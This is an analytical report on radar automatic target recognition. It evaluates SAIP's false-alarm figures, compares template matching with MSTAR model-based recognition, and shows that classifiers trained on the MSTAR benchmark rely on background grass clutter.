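Novak and colleagues tested SAIP's full chain of detector, discriminators and two-stage classifier on 1,528 target images and about 30 square kilometers of clutter, all at 1.0-meter resolution.

| After this stage | Probability of detection | False alarms in 30 km² | False alarms per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.95 | 905 | about 30 |
| Discrimination | 0.90 | 30 | about 1 |
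| Classification | 0.80 | 3 | about 0.1 |

The discrimination stage removed most of the false alarms. One discriminator measured features such as an object's diameter and how its bright points were spread out, and the other measured brightness in rings around the center of the chip. At a detection probability of 0.95, either one alone would have left 12 or more false alarms per square kilometer. Together they left about one but missed a few more targets. The team chose how to combine the two scores after examining them for the same targets and false alarms that it used in the test, so some of this improvement might not carry over to new terrain.

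The classifier then received only 30 clutter objects and rejected 27 of them. It also rejected some real targets, which lowered detection from 0.90 to 0.80. That drop fits the chip test, in which the two-stage classifier labeled 11% of the target images unknown, since 89% of 0.90 is 0.80.

In the chip test, the two-stage classifier correctly named 70% of the target images. If the vehicles that passed discrimination were about as hard to name as the rest, the whole chain found and correctly named about 63% of the vehicles.

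The targets and the clutter came from separate collections. The radar imaged the vehicles in spotlight mode, holding its beam on one patch of ground, and the clutter in stripmap mode, sweeping it along a strip. The test therefore measured the detection rate on vehicles in the open at Redstone and the false-alarm rate on other land with no targets. No vehicle stood at the edge of a wood or between buildings, where the detector can miss one it would find on open grass.

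The confusers, the Humvee and the M35, also seem to be missing. The figure of 1,528 matches the number of images of the six target vehicles alone in the main chip test. In its own chip test, the two-stage classifier had misidentified 110 of 194 Humvee images as targets. A few parked Humvees in the clutter could have added as many false alarms as all 30 square kilometers produced.

### The same resolution, over 200 times the false alarms

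An earlier experiment by the same laboratory shows how much such results depend on the test. In *Effects of Polarization and Resolution* (1995), Novak, Halversen and colleagues searched 56 square kilometers around Stockbridge, New York, and used 136 images of tanks and howitzers under camouflage nets, though the templates came from vehicles without nets. They compared two resolutions, and also compared a radar that uses a single polarization (the orientation of the radio waves) with one that combines several to reduce graininess in the image. The table gives the number of false alarms left when the system detected 90% of the targets.

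| Resolution | Combined polarizations | Single polarization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 6 | 229 |
| 1.0 m | 1,115 | 12,610 |

With the best images, the system produced about one false alarm per ten square kilometers and classified every detected vehicle correctly. With 1.0-meter-resolution images and combined polarizations, it classified only 9 of the 68 howitzers correctly and misclassified 50 as tanks.

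SAIP also used 1.0-meter images with a single polarization. At the same detection rate of 0.90, it had about one false alarm per square kilometer, whereas the 1995 system had 225. SAIP reached its figure before the classifier sharpened the images, so superresolution can't explain the gap. The nets made the 1995 targets harder to recognize. The 1995 team also required the first two stages to keep every target, which lowered the thresholds and let in more clutter. The radars, landscapes and discriminators also differed, and no published test shows how much each difference mattered.

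The 1995 experiment also gave some of the best evidence that good results could carry over to a new area. The team had chosen its discrimination features by trying every combination of three or more on the test data, so the results show the best that those features could do. It then ran the system that combined polarizations at 0.3-meter resolution, with the same features, templates and thresholds, on another 18 square kilometers near Ayer, Massachusetts, a built-up area that the team considered very difficult. The detector marked 4,133 false objects among the houses, roads and railways. Discrimination reduced these to 1,019, and classification reduced them to three. That is 0.17 per square kilometer, close to the 0.11 at Stockbridge.

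The first search did not need the sharpest images. The team still ended with six false alarms when it used 1.0-meter images for detection and 0.3-meter images for the later stages, again with combined polarizations. This supports SAIP's plan to search at low resolution and then look again at high resolution, but the plan works only if the aircraft has time for the second look and the target is still there.

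### From three false alarms to a day's flying

At 0.1 false alarms per square kilometer, the 140,000 square kilometers that Global Hawk was projected to cover each day would yield 14,000 false alarms. That estimate extrapolates from a count of three objects to an area more than 4,600 times as large as the one where they were counted.

A count of three gives a very imprecise estimate of the false alarm rate. If false alarms occur independently and at the same average rate everywhere, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 per 30 square kilometers, or about 2,900 to 41,000 false alarms over a full day.

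The real uncertainty is larger because false alarms do not occur at the same rate everywhere. Sisterson and colleagues plotted more than 43,000 false alarms from the detection stage and found that their density varied far more from place to place than chance would produce. The average was 170 per square kilometer, compared with 30 in the clutter that Novak and colleagues used. If the later stages let through the same fraction, three in 905, Global Hawk would produce about 79,000 false alarms a day. That figure is only an illustration, because the radar and the detector's settings may have differed, but it is well outside the range calculated from the three objects.

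An alarm's usefulness also depends on how many targets there are. Suppose the 140,000 square kilometers contain 1,000 real targets. At a detection probability of 0.80, the system detects 800 of them and raises 14,000 false alarms, so about 5% of the alarms are true. With 2,900 false alarms the share would be 22%, and with 41,000 it would be 2%.

The same recognizer would look excellent over an area packed with military vehicles. When Sisterson and colleagues calculated how much computing power SAIP needed, they assumed a dense deployment of 25 targets per square kilometer. At that density, the system would mark 200 real vehicles for every false one, so more than 99% of its alarms would be true. A test on lined-up vehicles is much closer to this case than to a search for a missile launcher hidden in a province.

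### Analysts as the last filter

SAIP's designers meant it for aided recognition, where false alarms do less harm. Novak and colleagues also tested only part of it. The full system had filters that accounted for the terrain, identified buildings and other man-made clutter, compared new detections with older images, and checked whether groups of detections were arranged like a military unit.

The designers hoped that discrimination using all the filters would cut false alarms by a factor of up to about 100. The two discriminators in the test cut them by a factor of 30. Novak and colleagues did not test whether the full set would reach 100, but if it did so without losing more targets, the estimate of 14,000 false alarms a day would fall to a little over 4,000.

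Two analysts could conceivably have handled the workload. Sisterson and colleagues expected a new image about every minute, which gave each analyst two minutes per image. At 0.1 false alarms per square kilometer, a minute of flying would produce about ten, leaving an analyst 12 seconds for each, minus any time spent on real targets. The designers also required an analyst to look at all the imagery, at least at low resolution, so someone might still notice a target the computer missed.

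*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, a 1997 Air Force study by See, Davis and Kuperman, suggests that marking possible targets on an image does not always help the observer. Twelve observers looked for a Scud missile launcher in radar images from an F-15E fighter. The system was not SAIP, and its resolution was coarser, about 1.2 meters. Each observer saw the same 180 images with and without four boxes marking possible targets. On average, the boxes made the observers more confident, but no more accurate and no faster. When all four boxes were false alarms, the observers did worse than with no boxes at all. They did best when most of the boxes were on vehicles.

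See and colleagues also cite a 1986 study in which people found 67% of targets without help, 90% with an aid that made one false alarm per image, and 67% when the aid made three. Ten per image would be well past the point where that aid stopped helping, though SAIP's images covered much more ground and its analysts had more information. Every image in the 1997 experiment contained a launcher, so the observers never had to decide whether there was anything to find, as they usually would in a real search.

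In the spring of 1997, SAIP was installed in a military van and processed radar images from a U-2 aircraft during two field exercises, the Army's Task Force XXI at Fort Irwin, California, and Roving Sands in New Mexico. Sisterson and colleagues list seven flights in New Mexico, with almost 24 hours of data collection and 1,529 batches of images. The system ran reliably and kept up with the radar, and the analysts "seemed pleased" with its general capabilities. Sisterson and colleagues give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for either exercise. They describe a report in under five minutes as a design goal but do not say how long the analysts took.

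## Did model-based recognition cope with changed conditions better than template matching?

Engineers turned to model-based recognition to avoid template libraries as large as the one planned for SAIP. DARPA and the Air Force built MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) to predict a vehicle's radar image instead of storing it.

Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) argued in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that a recognizer using a predictive model can adjust the model to a new situation while it runs, without retraining, while one that relies on measured images can handle only the situations in which someone has measured the vehicle.

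### How a template matcher goes wrong

A radar template matcher of the simplest kind, like the infrared ones the Army tested, gives a chip the label of the stored view with the smallest average squared difference in brightness. Once the computer has evened out the overall brightness of the two images and lined them up, it calculates this mean squared error as

E = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − tᵢ)²

where N is the number of pixels, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the chip and tᵢ is the brightness of the same pixel in the template. If even the smallest error exceeds a rejection threshold, the computer answers "unknown".

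An invented four-pixel example shows how a turned turret can affect template matching. The tank's template has the values 8, 2, 2, 6, and the personnel carrier's has 3, 7, 2, 5.

| Chip | Pixel values | Error against tank | Error against carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, turret forward | 9, 2, 1, 6 | 0.5 | 15.75 |
| Same tank, turret turned | 2, 9, 1, 6 | 21.5 | 1.75 |

The turret moved one bright echo by one pixel. The formula penalizes that movement twice, at the pixel where the template has the echo and at the pixel where the chip has it, and squaring makes both penalties large. A rejection threshold of 3 gives no protection, because the computer accepts the second chip as a carrier.

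Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a Lincoln Laboratory study for the Defense Department, wrote that template matching can give good results when the target's appearance is known, the background is statistically uniform, and the target covers enough pixels, usually 50 to 100. It is harder to use when the target's appearance varies, as a truck's does with its load and canvas roof. Dudgeon called measuring, storing and modeling all the variations in combination "an onerous task indeed".

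The number of templates multiplies with each condition that can vary. A hypothetical library of ten vehicles at 72 aspect angles needs 720 templates. Ten depression angles raise the number to 7,200, and 36 turret positions raise it to 259,200. Five optional fittings, each of which may be present or absent, bring it to 8,294,400. The computer would not have to search all of these, because the aircraft knows its own depression angle, which rules out nine-tenths of the library. But 72 aspect angles may be too few. Jones and Bhanu (2001), in *Recognizing articulated objects in SAR images*, found that very few of a vehicle's bright points stay visible continuously through even five degrees of rotation. They stored a reference for every degree, which would make the hypothetical library five times as large.

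Collecting the images would be harder than storing them. To image one tank by radar in every combination of turret position and fittings, a crew would have to rearrange it 1,152 times, and an aircraft would have to circle it after each change. For most foreign vehicles, the Air Force could borrow one example at best.

Designers could cut the number of templates by leaving out changes that made little difference, such as missing side skirts in the SAIP test, where added fuel drums did matter. They could also use one template for several versions of a vehicle. Worrell, Parker and Bryant report that such mixture templates improved both the labels and the estimates of which way the vehicle faced. They had measured large differences on radar between vehicles of the same type, but only for some types.

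### Predict, compare, revise

By 1996 engineers had published designs for three main parts of the MSTAR recognizer: a search module that proposes and refines guesses, a prediction module, and a matching module. Together with a detector and a feature extractor, they work in a loop:

1. The detector finds a region that may contain a vehicle.
2. A quick comparison suggests a few candidates, such as "T-72, hull at 40 degrees, turret forward".
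3. The prediction module calculates from a geometric model which radar features that candidate should produce.
4. The feature extractor measures the same kinds of feature in the real image.
5. The matching module scores how well the two sets agree.
6. The search module revises the guess, perhaps by turning the turret or adding fuel drums, and the computer returns to step 3.

The loop ends when no revision improves the score enough to be worth the computing time. The computer then reports the best candidate, or "unknown" if that candidate scores poorly.

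Searching in stages avoids having to try every combination. With the depression angle known, the example above still has 829,440 combinations of vehicle, aspect, turret and fittings. Suppose the computer first tries all 720 combinations of vehicle and aspect with the turret forward and no fittings. It keeps the best five, tries 36 turret positions for each, keeps the best five again, and tries the five fittings one at a time on each. This takes 720 + 180 + 25 = 925 predictions.

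With this shortcut, a turned turret can make the true vehicle score badly in the first round, and the computer then drops it before the step where turning the turret would have fixed the match. SAIP's two-stage classifier could fail in a similar way because it kept only its five best types, and 5% of the time the right one was not among them.

Every state that designers add to help a recognizer accept altered targets also gives it another chance to mistake a truck or a scout car for a target. Suppose a confuser has one chance in 10,000 of matching any single predicted state of a tank closely enough to pass. If the computer tries all 1,152 combinations of turret and fittings, and the chances are independent, the confuser has about an 11% chance of matching at least one. Neighboring turret positions look alike, so the true figure would be lower. A template library that covered the same states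 would have the same weakness.

### What the prediction had to get right

The prediction module replaces the missing reference images, so its errors become the recognizer's errors. Xpatch, the prediction program that Jones and Bhanu used, traces rays from the radar to a computer model of the vehicle and between its surfaces, then adds up what returns. The result depends on details that are barely visible in a photograph. At a wavelength of three centimeters, placing one reflecting surface 7.5 millimeters too far back lengthens the round trip by half a wavelength, so two echoes that should reinforce each other cancel.

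The models that Jones and Bhanu adapted from commercial drawings had between 5,345 and 32,954 flat facets. A tank-sized box has a surface of about 100 square meters, so even 32,954 facets would average more than five centimeters across. Flat armor needs few facets, which leaves more for the complicated parts, but nobody could expect such a model to place every bracket and hinge within millimeters. Real tanks also differ from one another by more than that.

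Interference between echoes in the same pixel also gives radar images a grainy pattern called speckle. Dudgeon noted that turning the vehicle by a few degrees leaves its shape nearly unchanged but alters the speckle considerably. This makes the exact pattern practically impossible to predict, so recognizers usually treat speckle as random.

*Reasoning support and uncertainty prediction in model-based vision SAR ATR* (Keydel, Williams and colleagues, 1999) describes how the MSTAR predictor calculated a probability distribution for the strength of each echo. The recognizer could then tolerate a large error in an echo that fluctuates widely but penalize the same error in a steady one. The predictor also linked each predicted feature to the part of the vehicle that produced it, so the recognizer could score the parts separately.

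It is hard to tell from a template which part of a vehicle produced a given echo. If a bright echo is missing from the rear of a supposed T-72, a template matcher records only a larger total error. A model-based recognizer can link the missing echo to a specific part. If that part is a fuel drum, the recognizer can test the same tank without the drum. If it is the hull, there is good reason to test another vehicle.

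### The extended operating conditions

Beyond views from all around the vehicle, MSTAR's list of extended operating conditions, as Keydel and colleagues give it, covers:

- **Depression angle.** A vehicle 2.5 meters high casts a radar shadow about nine meters long at a depression angle of 15 degrees, but only about four meters long at 30 degrees. The surfaces that face the radar change too.
- **Squint angle.** This is the angle between the flight path and the radar beam. The direction in which the aircraft moves helps determine how the image is laid out, so two images taken from the same viewing direction can still differ.
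- **Articulation.** Parts of the vehicle move: a turret turns, or a launcher raises its missile.
- **Configuration.** Crews add or remove equipment such as fuel drums.
- **Occlusion.** Something between the radar and the vehicle hides part of it.
- **Layover.** The echo from a tall object lands on top of the vehicle in the image.
- **Variation within a type.** Two vehicles with the same name differ in how a factory or workshop built and repaired them.

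In a radar image, the top of a tree appears shifted toward the radar, an effect called layover that ordinary photographs don't have. It occurs because a radar places each echo according to its distance, and the top of a tree is closer to an aircraft than its foot is. The shift equals the tree's height times the tangent of the depression angle, so at 30 degrees the top of a ten-meter tree shifts by nearly six meters. A tree standing five meters behind a tank can therefore cover the tank with its own echoes. The same tree in front of the tank would cast a shadow 17 meters long and could hide it altogether.

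Trees that partly hide a vehicle are a harder problem for template matching than turret rotation. A turret has a limited number of positions, but a tree can be any size and stand anywhere, so no template library can cover every way it might hide a vehicle. A model-based recognizer can assume that, for example, the rear third of the vehicle is hidden and match only the remaining parts, although this leaves less evidence for telling one vehicle from another.

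In 1998, two of the program's engineers, Mossing and Ross, evaluated how sensitive recognition performance was to these conditions. Their evaluation is listed in the Air Force Research Laboratory's bibliography, *Publications involving the MSTAR Public Release Data* (2004). A university group published experiments on two of the conditions, turned turrets and different vehicles of the same type, with counts detailed enough to work through.

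### What stays put when a turret turns

Grinnell Jones and Bir Bhanu, of the University of California, Riverside, looked for parts of the radar image that stay the same when a tank's turret turns. They worked with scattering centers, the points from which strong echoes seem to come. In the image, a scattering center is a pixel brighter than its eight neighbors. Many of a tank's scattering centers belong to the hull, which doesn't move with the turret.

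Jones and Bhanu began with Xpatch images of three tanks and a Scud missile launcher at every degree of aspect. They turned the simulated turrets by 60 or 90 degrees and raised the missile. On average, 48% of the 50 strongest points stayed in exactly the same pixel. The figure was lowest for the American M1A1, at about 38%, because its turret is large for the size of the tank.

For each pair of points in the test image, their recognizer measured how far apart the points were along each axis of the image, then looked up that spacing in a table built from the unaltered vehicles. The table listed every combination of vehicle and aspect angle at which some pair had the same spacing, and each of those combinations received a vote. The recognizer chose the combination with the most votes.

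Voting can identify a vehicle even when about half of its points have moved. Fifty points form 1,225 pairs. If 24 of the points stay in place, 276 pairs keep their old spacing and vote for the right vehicle at the right angle, while the votes from displaced points scatter over many wrong answers. In 2,520 trials on simulated images, the recognizer picked the correct vehicle out of four 93% of the time. It identified the Scud launcher and the T-80 in every image but the M1A1 in only 84%. Its failures on the T-72 generally came at angles where few points had stayed in place.

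Real images were much less stable than simulated ones. In MSTAR radar images of a T-72 and a ZSU-23/4, a tracked antiaircraft gun, only 16.5% of the 40 strongest points stayed in exactly the same pixel when the turret was turned 45 degrees from straight ahead. The simulated turrets had turned further, so the share should, if anything, have been higher in the real images. About seven unmoved points out of 40 leave 21 useful pairs out of 780, probably too few to stand out from chance matches.

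Part of the difference came from the procedure. Xpatch put every simulated image on the same grid, but the researchers had to align the real images by shifting them a whole number of pixels, which can leave a point just across a pixel boundary. They concluded that real images also vary more. A designer who had worked only with simulated images would have chosen the simple recognizer, because it did well on them.

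For the real images, Jones and Bhanu made three changes. They let a point move to a neighboring pixel, which raised the share of matching points to 56.5%. They also required the two echoes to have similar strength, and they counted votes together only if the pairs agreed on how far the whole vehicle had shifted in the image.

The first two rules are loose. Forty points, each with a square of nine acceptable pixels, can cover 360 pixels, and a tank at this resolution covers only a few hundred, so many of the matches must be accidental. The strength limit allowed a change of 9%, but on a logarithmic scale to which the researchers had added 100. For an echo equivalent to one square meter of reflecting area, 9% is nine decibels, a factor of about eight in power. The third rule probably did much to separate true matches from accidental ones, since accidental matches seldom agree on a single shift.

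With these changes, the recognizer identified every T-72 and ZSU-23/4 correctly when it had to choose between the two. The researchers then added a BRDM-2, a wheeled scout car, as a confuser and allowed the answer "unknown" for any vehicle with fewer than 2,100 votes.

| Test vehicle | Labeled T-72 | Labeled ZSU-23/4 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72, turret turned | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| ZSU-23/4, turret turned | 0 | 92 | 2 |
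| BRDM-2 | 32 | 0 | 222 |

None of the recognizer's reference images showed a turned turret. A template library would need 129,600 images of each vehicle at each depression angle to cover every turret position at every aspect angle in one-degree steps, whereas Jones and Bhanu used 360.

The test was still easy, however. Guessing would have been right half the time, and the two vehicles are unusually simple to tell apart because the ZSU-23/4's scattering centers spread over a larger area. The researchers chose the number of points and the tolerances that gave the best results on these same images, although forced-choice accuracy stayed at 100% with anywhere from 14 to 40 points. The system did worst on the scout car. Without the vote threshold, it classified every image of the car as a T-72, and with the threshold it still did so 12.6% of the time.

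Jones and Bhanu also did not compare their method with template matching. They ruled templates out because covering every turret position would take too many of them, but that does not show how well a modest set with the turret forward would have done. Much of a tank's image comes from the hull, which a template matcher also compares.

### Another tank of the same type

In the turret test, the reference and test images showed the same two physical vehicles. In *Increasing the Discrimination of SAR Recognition Models*, Bhanu and Jones tested the harder case of recognizing different vehicles of the same types. They built the references from one T-72 and one BMP-2 and tested on two others of each type, which carried different external equipment.

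When the computer had to pick one of the two types, it was right 95.2% of the time. The researchers then added a BTR-70 personnel carrier and the ZSU-23/4 to the list of possible answers and kept the same test vehicles. Accuracy fell to 92.3%, so the error rate rose by more than half, from 4.8% to 7.7%. Four types is still a very short list. According to Ross and Mossing, MSTAR's evaluators counted scalability, the effect of adding targets, among the concepts the program had helped develop.

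Bhanu and Jones recovered some of the loss by giving less weight to pairs of points that several vehicles share. The best weighting for four vehicles reached 94.2%. They put the remaining loss from using four vehicles instead of two at one percentage point, but this compares the weighted score for four with the unweighted score for two. The best weighted score for two was 95.8%, so the loss was about 1.6 points. They also chose the weightings and other settings by their results on the test images, so a new set of tanks would probably give lower scores.

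The scores fell much further once the recognizer could return "unknown" and the test included the scout car. This table shows the counts for one of the better weightings.

| Test vehicle | BMP-2 | T-72 | BTR-70 | ZSU-23/4 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two other BMP-2s | 179 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 32 |
| Two other T-72s | 4 | 143 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| BRDM-2 | 30 | 6 | 32 | 0 | 178 |

The recognizer identified 78% of the targets correctly and mistook the scout car for a target 28% of the time. In the turret test, the figures were 99% and 13%. The two tests also differed in depression angle and in the number of vehicles on the list, so the new tanks do not account for the whole decline. But Bhanu and Jones had also concluded in earlier work that differences between vehicles of one type were a greater challenge than turned turrets.

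They had also found partly hidden vehicles easier to recognize than different vehicles of the same type, but that ranking deserves less trust. No radar images of real vehicles behind real cover were publicly available, so the researchers simulated cover by deleting scattering centers from one side of the image. These images came from the same four vehicles that had supplied the references. A real tree would also have changed some of the remaining echoes.

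SAIP's template matcher was tested on much the same problem as this recognizer and did better. At a similar resolution, it correctly identified 96% of the second and third examples of its targets and rejected 88% of its confusers, with ten target types instead of four. The comparison is loose because the confusers were different vehicles and each team set its own thresholds. But it does not support the idea that templates fail as soon as a tank carries different equipment, or that local features cope better.

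Bhanu and Jones called their method model-based, but for the real vehicles they built each model from measured radar images, as a designer of templates would. Their recognizer combined a measured library, like a template matcher's, with local features like MSTAR's. It avoided errors of prediction, but differences between tanks of the same type still hurt its performance. A recognizer that predicts the image from a drawing has to deal with both those differences and errors in the drawing.

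### A model of one particular tank

Geometric models had one advantage over templates, which was that engineers could build them from photographs, blueprints and other intelligence (Williams, Wojdacki and colleagues, 1999, *Development of class models for model-based automatic target recognition*). An analyst could add a new fuel drum to the drawing without finding a tank that carried one. This addressed the problem of collecting data on 1,152 arrangements of a borrowed vehicle.

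But a model made this way describes one vehicle with a particular serial number, because engineers check the drawing against that vehicle. Williams and colleagues therefore worked on "class models" meant to represent a whole type of vehicle. The difficulty had moved to choosing which details to include. A drawing of one T-72 shows dents, brackets and toolboxes that another T-72 may lack. If engineers leave out everything that varies, the drawing fits more T-72s but loses details that distinguish a T-72 from other tanks.

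Confusers pose a worse version of the same problem. Dudgeon pointed out that designers may not know enough about a confusing object to model it. No one can model every civilian truck, tractor and construction machine in a country, but the recognizer still has to reject them. Better physics in the prediction module would not help with a vehicle that designers had not modeled.

Dudgeon suggested using context, meaning prior information and data from other sensors, to reduce the number of possibilities. If earlier reports place only T-72s in an area, the computer has fewer vehicle types to consider and fewer chances to make a mistake. This works for both model-based recognition and template matching, but it makes both depend on the earlier reports being right.

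On this evidence, modeling narrowed the gap when engineers could describe the change as a movement of known parts on a known vehicle. The turret experiment supports this, although its references came from measurements. Modeling had no measured advantage over templates for different vehicles of the same type, and the work on class models suggests that the drawings now caused the problem that the image library had caused before.

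None of these experiments measured the MSTAR system itself. Settling the question would require testing that system and a good template matcher on the same sequestered images, including confusers, and comparing the results condition by condition. Outsiders had little evidence at the time. In 1999, several years into the program, Jones and Bhanu wrote that no one else had published a paper on recognizing articulated objects in SAR images. Nearly a decade later, specialists from more than ten NATO countries and organizations were still comparing a range of classification algorithms on radar imagery, according to *Ground Target Automatic Recognition by Radar Final Report of NATO RTO SET-053/RTG-29* (Kempf, Vignaud and colleagues, 2008).

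## What do near-perfect scores on the MSTAR data measure?

Outside researchers could not easily test the MSTAR recognizer, but in the late 1990s DARPA and the Air Force released some of the program's radar image chips, which researchers could use to test their own recognizers. The set became the standard benchmark for radar recognition, and neural networks now classify about 99% of its test chips correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the vehicle in every chip and trained a network on what remained. The network still identified 73.3% of the test vehicles correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

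### Fourteen vehicles on grass

The public chips show ten types of vehicle: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 troop carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23/4 antiaircraft gun, a ZIL-131 truck and a D7 bulldozer. Each chip has one vehicle at its center, on flat grass, and the set covers views from all sides. In the standard experiment, researchers train a recognizer on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees.

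The set contains very few individual vehicles. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists three BMP-2s, three T-72s and one vehicle of each other type. The 3,671 training chips and the 3,203 test chips show the same fourteen vehicles. The depression angle differs by two degrees between the training and test chips, which lengthens the shadow of a 2.5-meter-high vehicle from 8.2 meters to about 9.3. This is a small change compared with those on MSTAR's list of extended operating conditions. Only three of the ten types have public images at depression angles of 30 and 45 degrees.

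The standard test also has no confusers and no "unknown" answer. SAIP's template matcher had to recognize individual tanks it had no templates for and reject Humvees, so its 93.9% may well be the more impressive score.

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of all studies of radar target recognition still use the MSTAR chips. The MSTAR release includes the phase of each echo and the viewing angles as well as the images, and it has similar numbers of images for most target types. Once results had accumulated, anyone with a new method needed a score on the same chips to compare it with earlier methods.

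Those comparisons are less reliable than they look. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended ones. Developers have also had the test chips for over two decades, so they can keep whichever version of a network scores best on them. Among near-perfect scores, a lead of 0.2 percentage points is a difference of six chips.

### How networks reached 99%

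Most of the leading recognizers are convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across the chip, and each filter responds to a pattern such as a bright spot beside a dark edge. Later layers combine the responses into larger patterns and finally into a score for each vehicle type. A training procedure, rather than a designer, sets the filters by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce errors on the training chips.

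Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, trace this approach to two 2016 papers. Researchers raised accuracy by compensating for the small training set of a few thousand chips. One method is to add copies of each chip with the vehicle shifted slightly. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, got 95.5% without shifted copies and 98.2% with them. Another method is to start with filters already trained on ordinary photographs. This raised one large network's score from 55% to 98% in Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*.

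Training makes a classifier rely more on any pattern that lowers its error, wherever the pattern lies in the image chip, because the procedure doesn't mark which pixels belong to the vehicle.

### What the grass gives away

Several groups have measured a shortcut in the MSTAR chips like the one in a popular story about a military neural network, which seemed to find tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Nobody appears to have documented the experiment in the story.

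Each vehicle probably stood on the same patch of ground when the aircraft imaged it at 17 degrees and again at 15. Grass differs from patch to patch in height, density and moisture, which all affect its radar echo. A network that has learned the texture of the BTR-70's patch can then label a BTR-70 correctly from the ground alone. Shaya notes that the collection details that could confirm where the vehicles stood are not public, but Liu and colleagues report that most of the public images come from a single location.

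Schumacher and Rosenbach's 2004 paper *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR* compared classification results on the MSTAR chips with results on images from QinetiQ, a British defense company. The QinetiQ set had 4,006 images of nine vehicle types at the same resolution as MSTAR, but the vehicles were off-center and the clutter was stronger. According to Shaya, this paper and a 2005 paper by Schumacher and Schiller showed that several recognition methods scored high on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that was identical in the training and test images. Both papers warned against extrapolating MSTAR scores to real conditions. The comparison with the QinetiQ images can't isolate the effect of the clutter, because the position of the vehicles changed too.

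Removing the vehicle before training is a more direct test, because the network then has only the ground to learn from. Shaya reports that Zhou and colleagues got more than 40% accuracy this way in 2018. Shaya's own network scored 74.9% when a black square of 64 by 64 pixels covered the vehicle, and 73.3% with a 96-by-96 square, which left only a frame 16 pixels wide. The vehicles are roughly 40 pixels across, and the frame starts about nine meters from the center of the image. The tip of a long shadow could reach it on one side, but most of it is grass. A smaller network, trained from scratch, scored 61.8% on the same frame and 39.9% on a frame only eight pixels wide.

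The brightness of the ground is one clue to a vehicle's type. Li and colleagues divided the average brightness of the vehicle by that of the clutter and found that this ratio varies by vehicle type, in much the same way in the training and test chips. Brightness can't explain Shaya's result, though, because Shaya rescaled each chip's contrast using only the visible pixels, which removes the overall brightness of the grass as a clue. The network was probably recognizing finer patterns.

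The background of an MSTAR chip is therefore informative. A network has to learn from the grass when it receives nothing else, but it might ignore the grass when the chip also contains a tank.

### Covering parts of the chip

Belloni and colleagues trained a network on whole chips, then blacked out parts of the test chips to find out which parts the network uses.

| Visible parts of the test chip | Accuracy |
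|---|---|
| Everything | 98% |
| Vehicle and background | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and background | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Background only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the background cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as large a drop as hiding the vehicle caused. This suggests that the network depended on the grass around the vehicle but doesn't prove it, because hiding the background also made the test images unlike any in its training data.

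An invented example shows how that alone can ruin the score. Suppose the network adds up points for each label. In a whole T-72 chip, the vehicle adds 4 points to "T-72" and 3 to "ZSU-23/4", and the grass adds 3 and 1, so the network picks "T-72" by 7 to 4. The tester then blacks out the grass. The network has never trained on a black surround, so the surround's effect on the points is arbitrary. If it adds 0 to "T-72" and 2 to "ZSU-23/4", the network picks the wrong label by 5 to 4, although the vehicle still favors the right one. In a network that trains on blacked-out chips, the same black surrounds every type and can't favor any of them, so the vehicle's points decide the label, 4 to 3.

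Two results suggest that something like this happened. Blacking out the shadow, which is already dark, lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points. From the background alone, the network labeled 97% of the ZIL trucks correctly but none of the T-62s or T-72s. Belloni and colleagues suspected that it might choose "ZIL" whenever it was uncertain. A network that labeled every odd-looking chip a ZIL would score 100% on ZILs without recognizing anything.

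Replacing the grass with other grass avoids most of this problem, because the vehicle still stands on something that looks like ground. Shaya reports that when Geng and colleagues swapped the clutter in the test chips, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. The edges of the pasted vehicle may have caused some of the drop, but a drop that large is good evidence that networks trained on whole chips use the background.

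Li and colleagues tried to measure how much the vehicle, the shadow and the background each contribute to a classifier's score. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing winnings among players who cooperated. Starting from a blank image chip, the computer adds the three regions one at a time and records how much each one raises the score. It repeats this for all six possible orders and averages the results for each region.

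The same calculation can be applied to the accuracies of Belloni and colleagues, assuming a blank chip scores 10%. The background raises accuracy by 13 points when it comes first (two of the six orders), 31 when it follows the vehicle alone, 11 when it follows the shadow alone, and 65 when it comes last (two orders). On average it adds 33 of the 88 points that the three regions add together, or about 38%, compared with 47% for the vehicle and 15% for the shadow.

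Li and colleagues measured how much each part of the image contributed to a network's score for the correct label, rather than to its accuracy. In one small network, the grass background contributed 36%, the vehicle 45% and the shadow 20%. Across eight networks, the background's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and the network with the highest share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%.

These shares are rough because Li and colleagues filled the hidden regions with faint noise, which is as unlike a network's training images as black is. In the calculation above, two-thirds of the background's share comes from the steps that add the background last, and those steps compare a whole chip with a vehicle on black.

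Another experiment by Li and colleagues is less open to this objection. They randomly brightened or dimmed the clutter in each chip, so the clutter's brightness no longer depended on the vehicle type. The background's share fell, which confirms that networks had been using brightness. The share stayed high in the largest networks, though, presumably because the texture of the grass was unchanged.

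### Training on the vehicle alone

A network that uses the background may not need it to score well. In 2018 experiments that Shaya summarizes, Heiligers and Huizing's network scored 97.6% on whole chips and relied on background clutter for six of the ten types. When they used only the vehicle, cut out along its outline, the score was 97.2%. Belloni and colleagues got 34% from the vehicle alone because they trained their network with grass in every chip and removed the grass only for the test.

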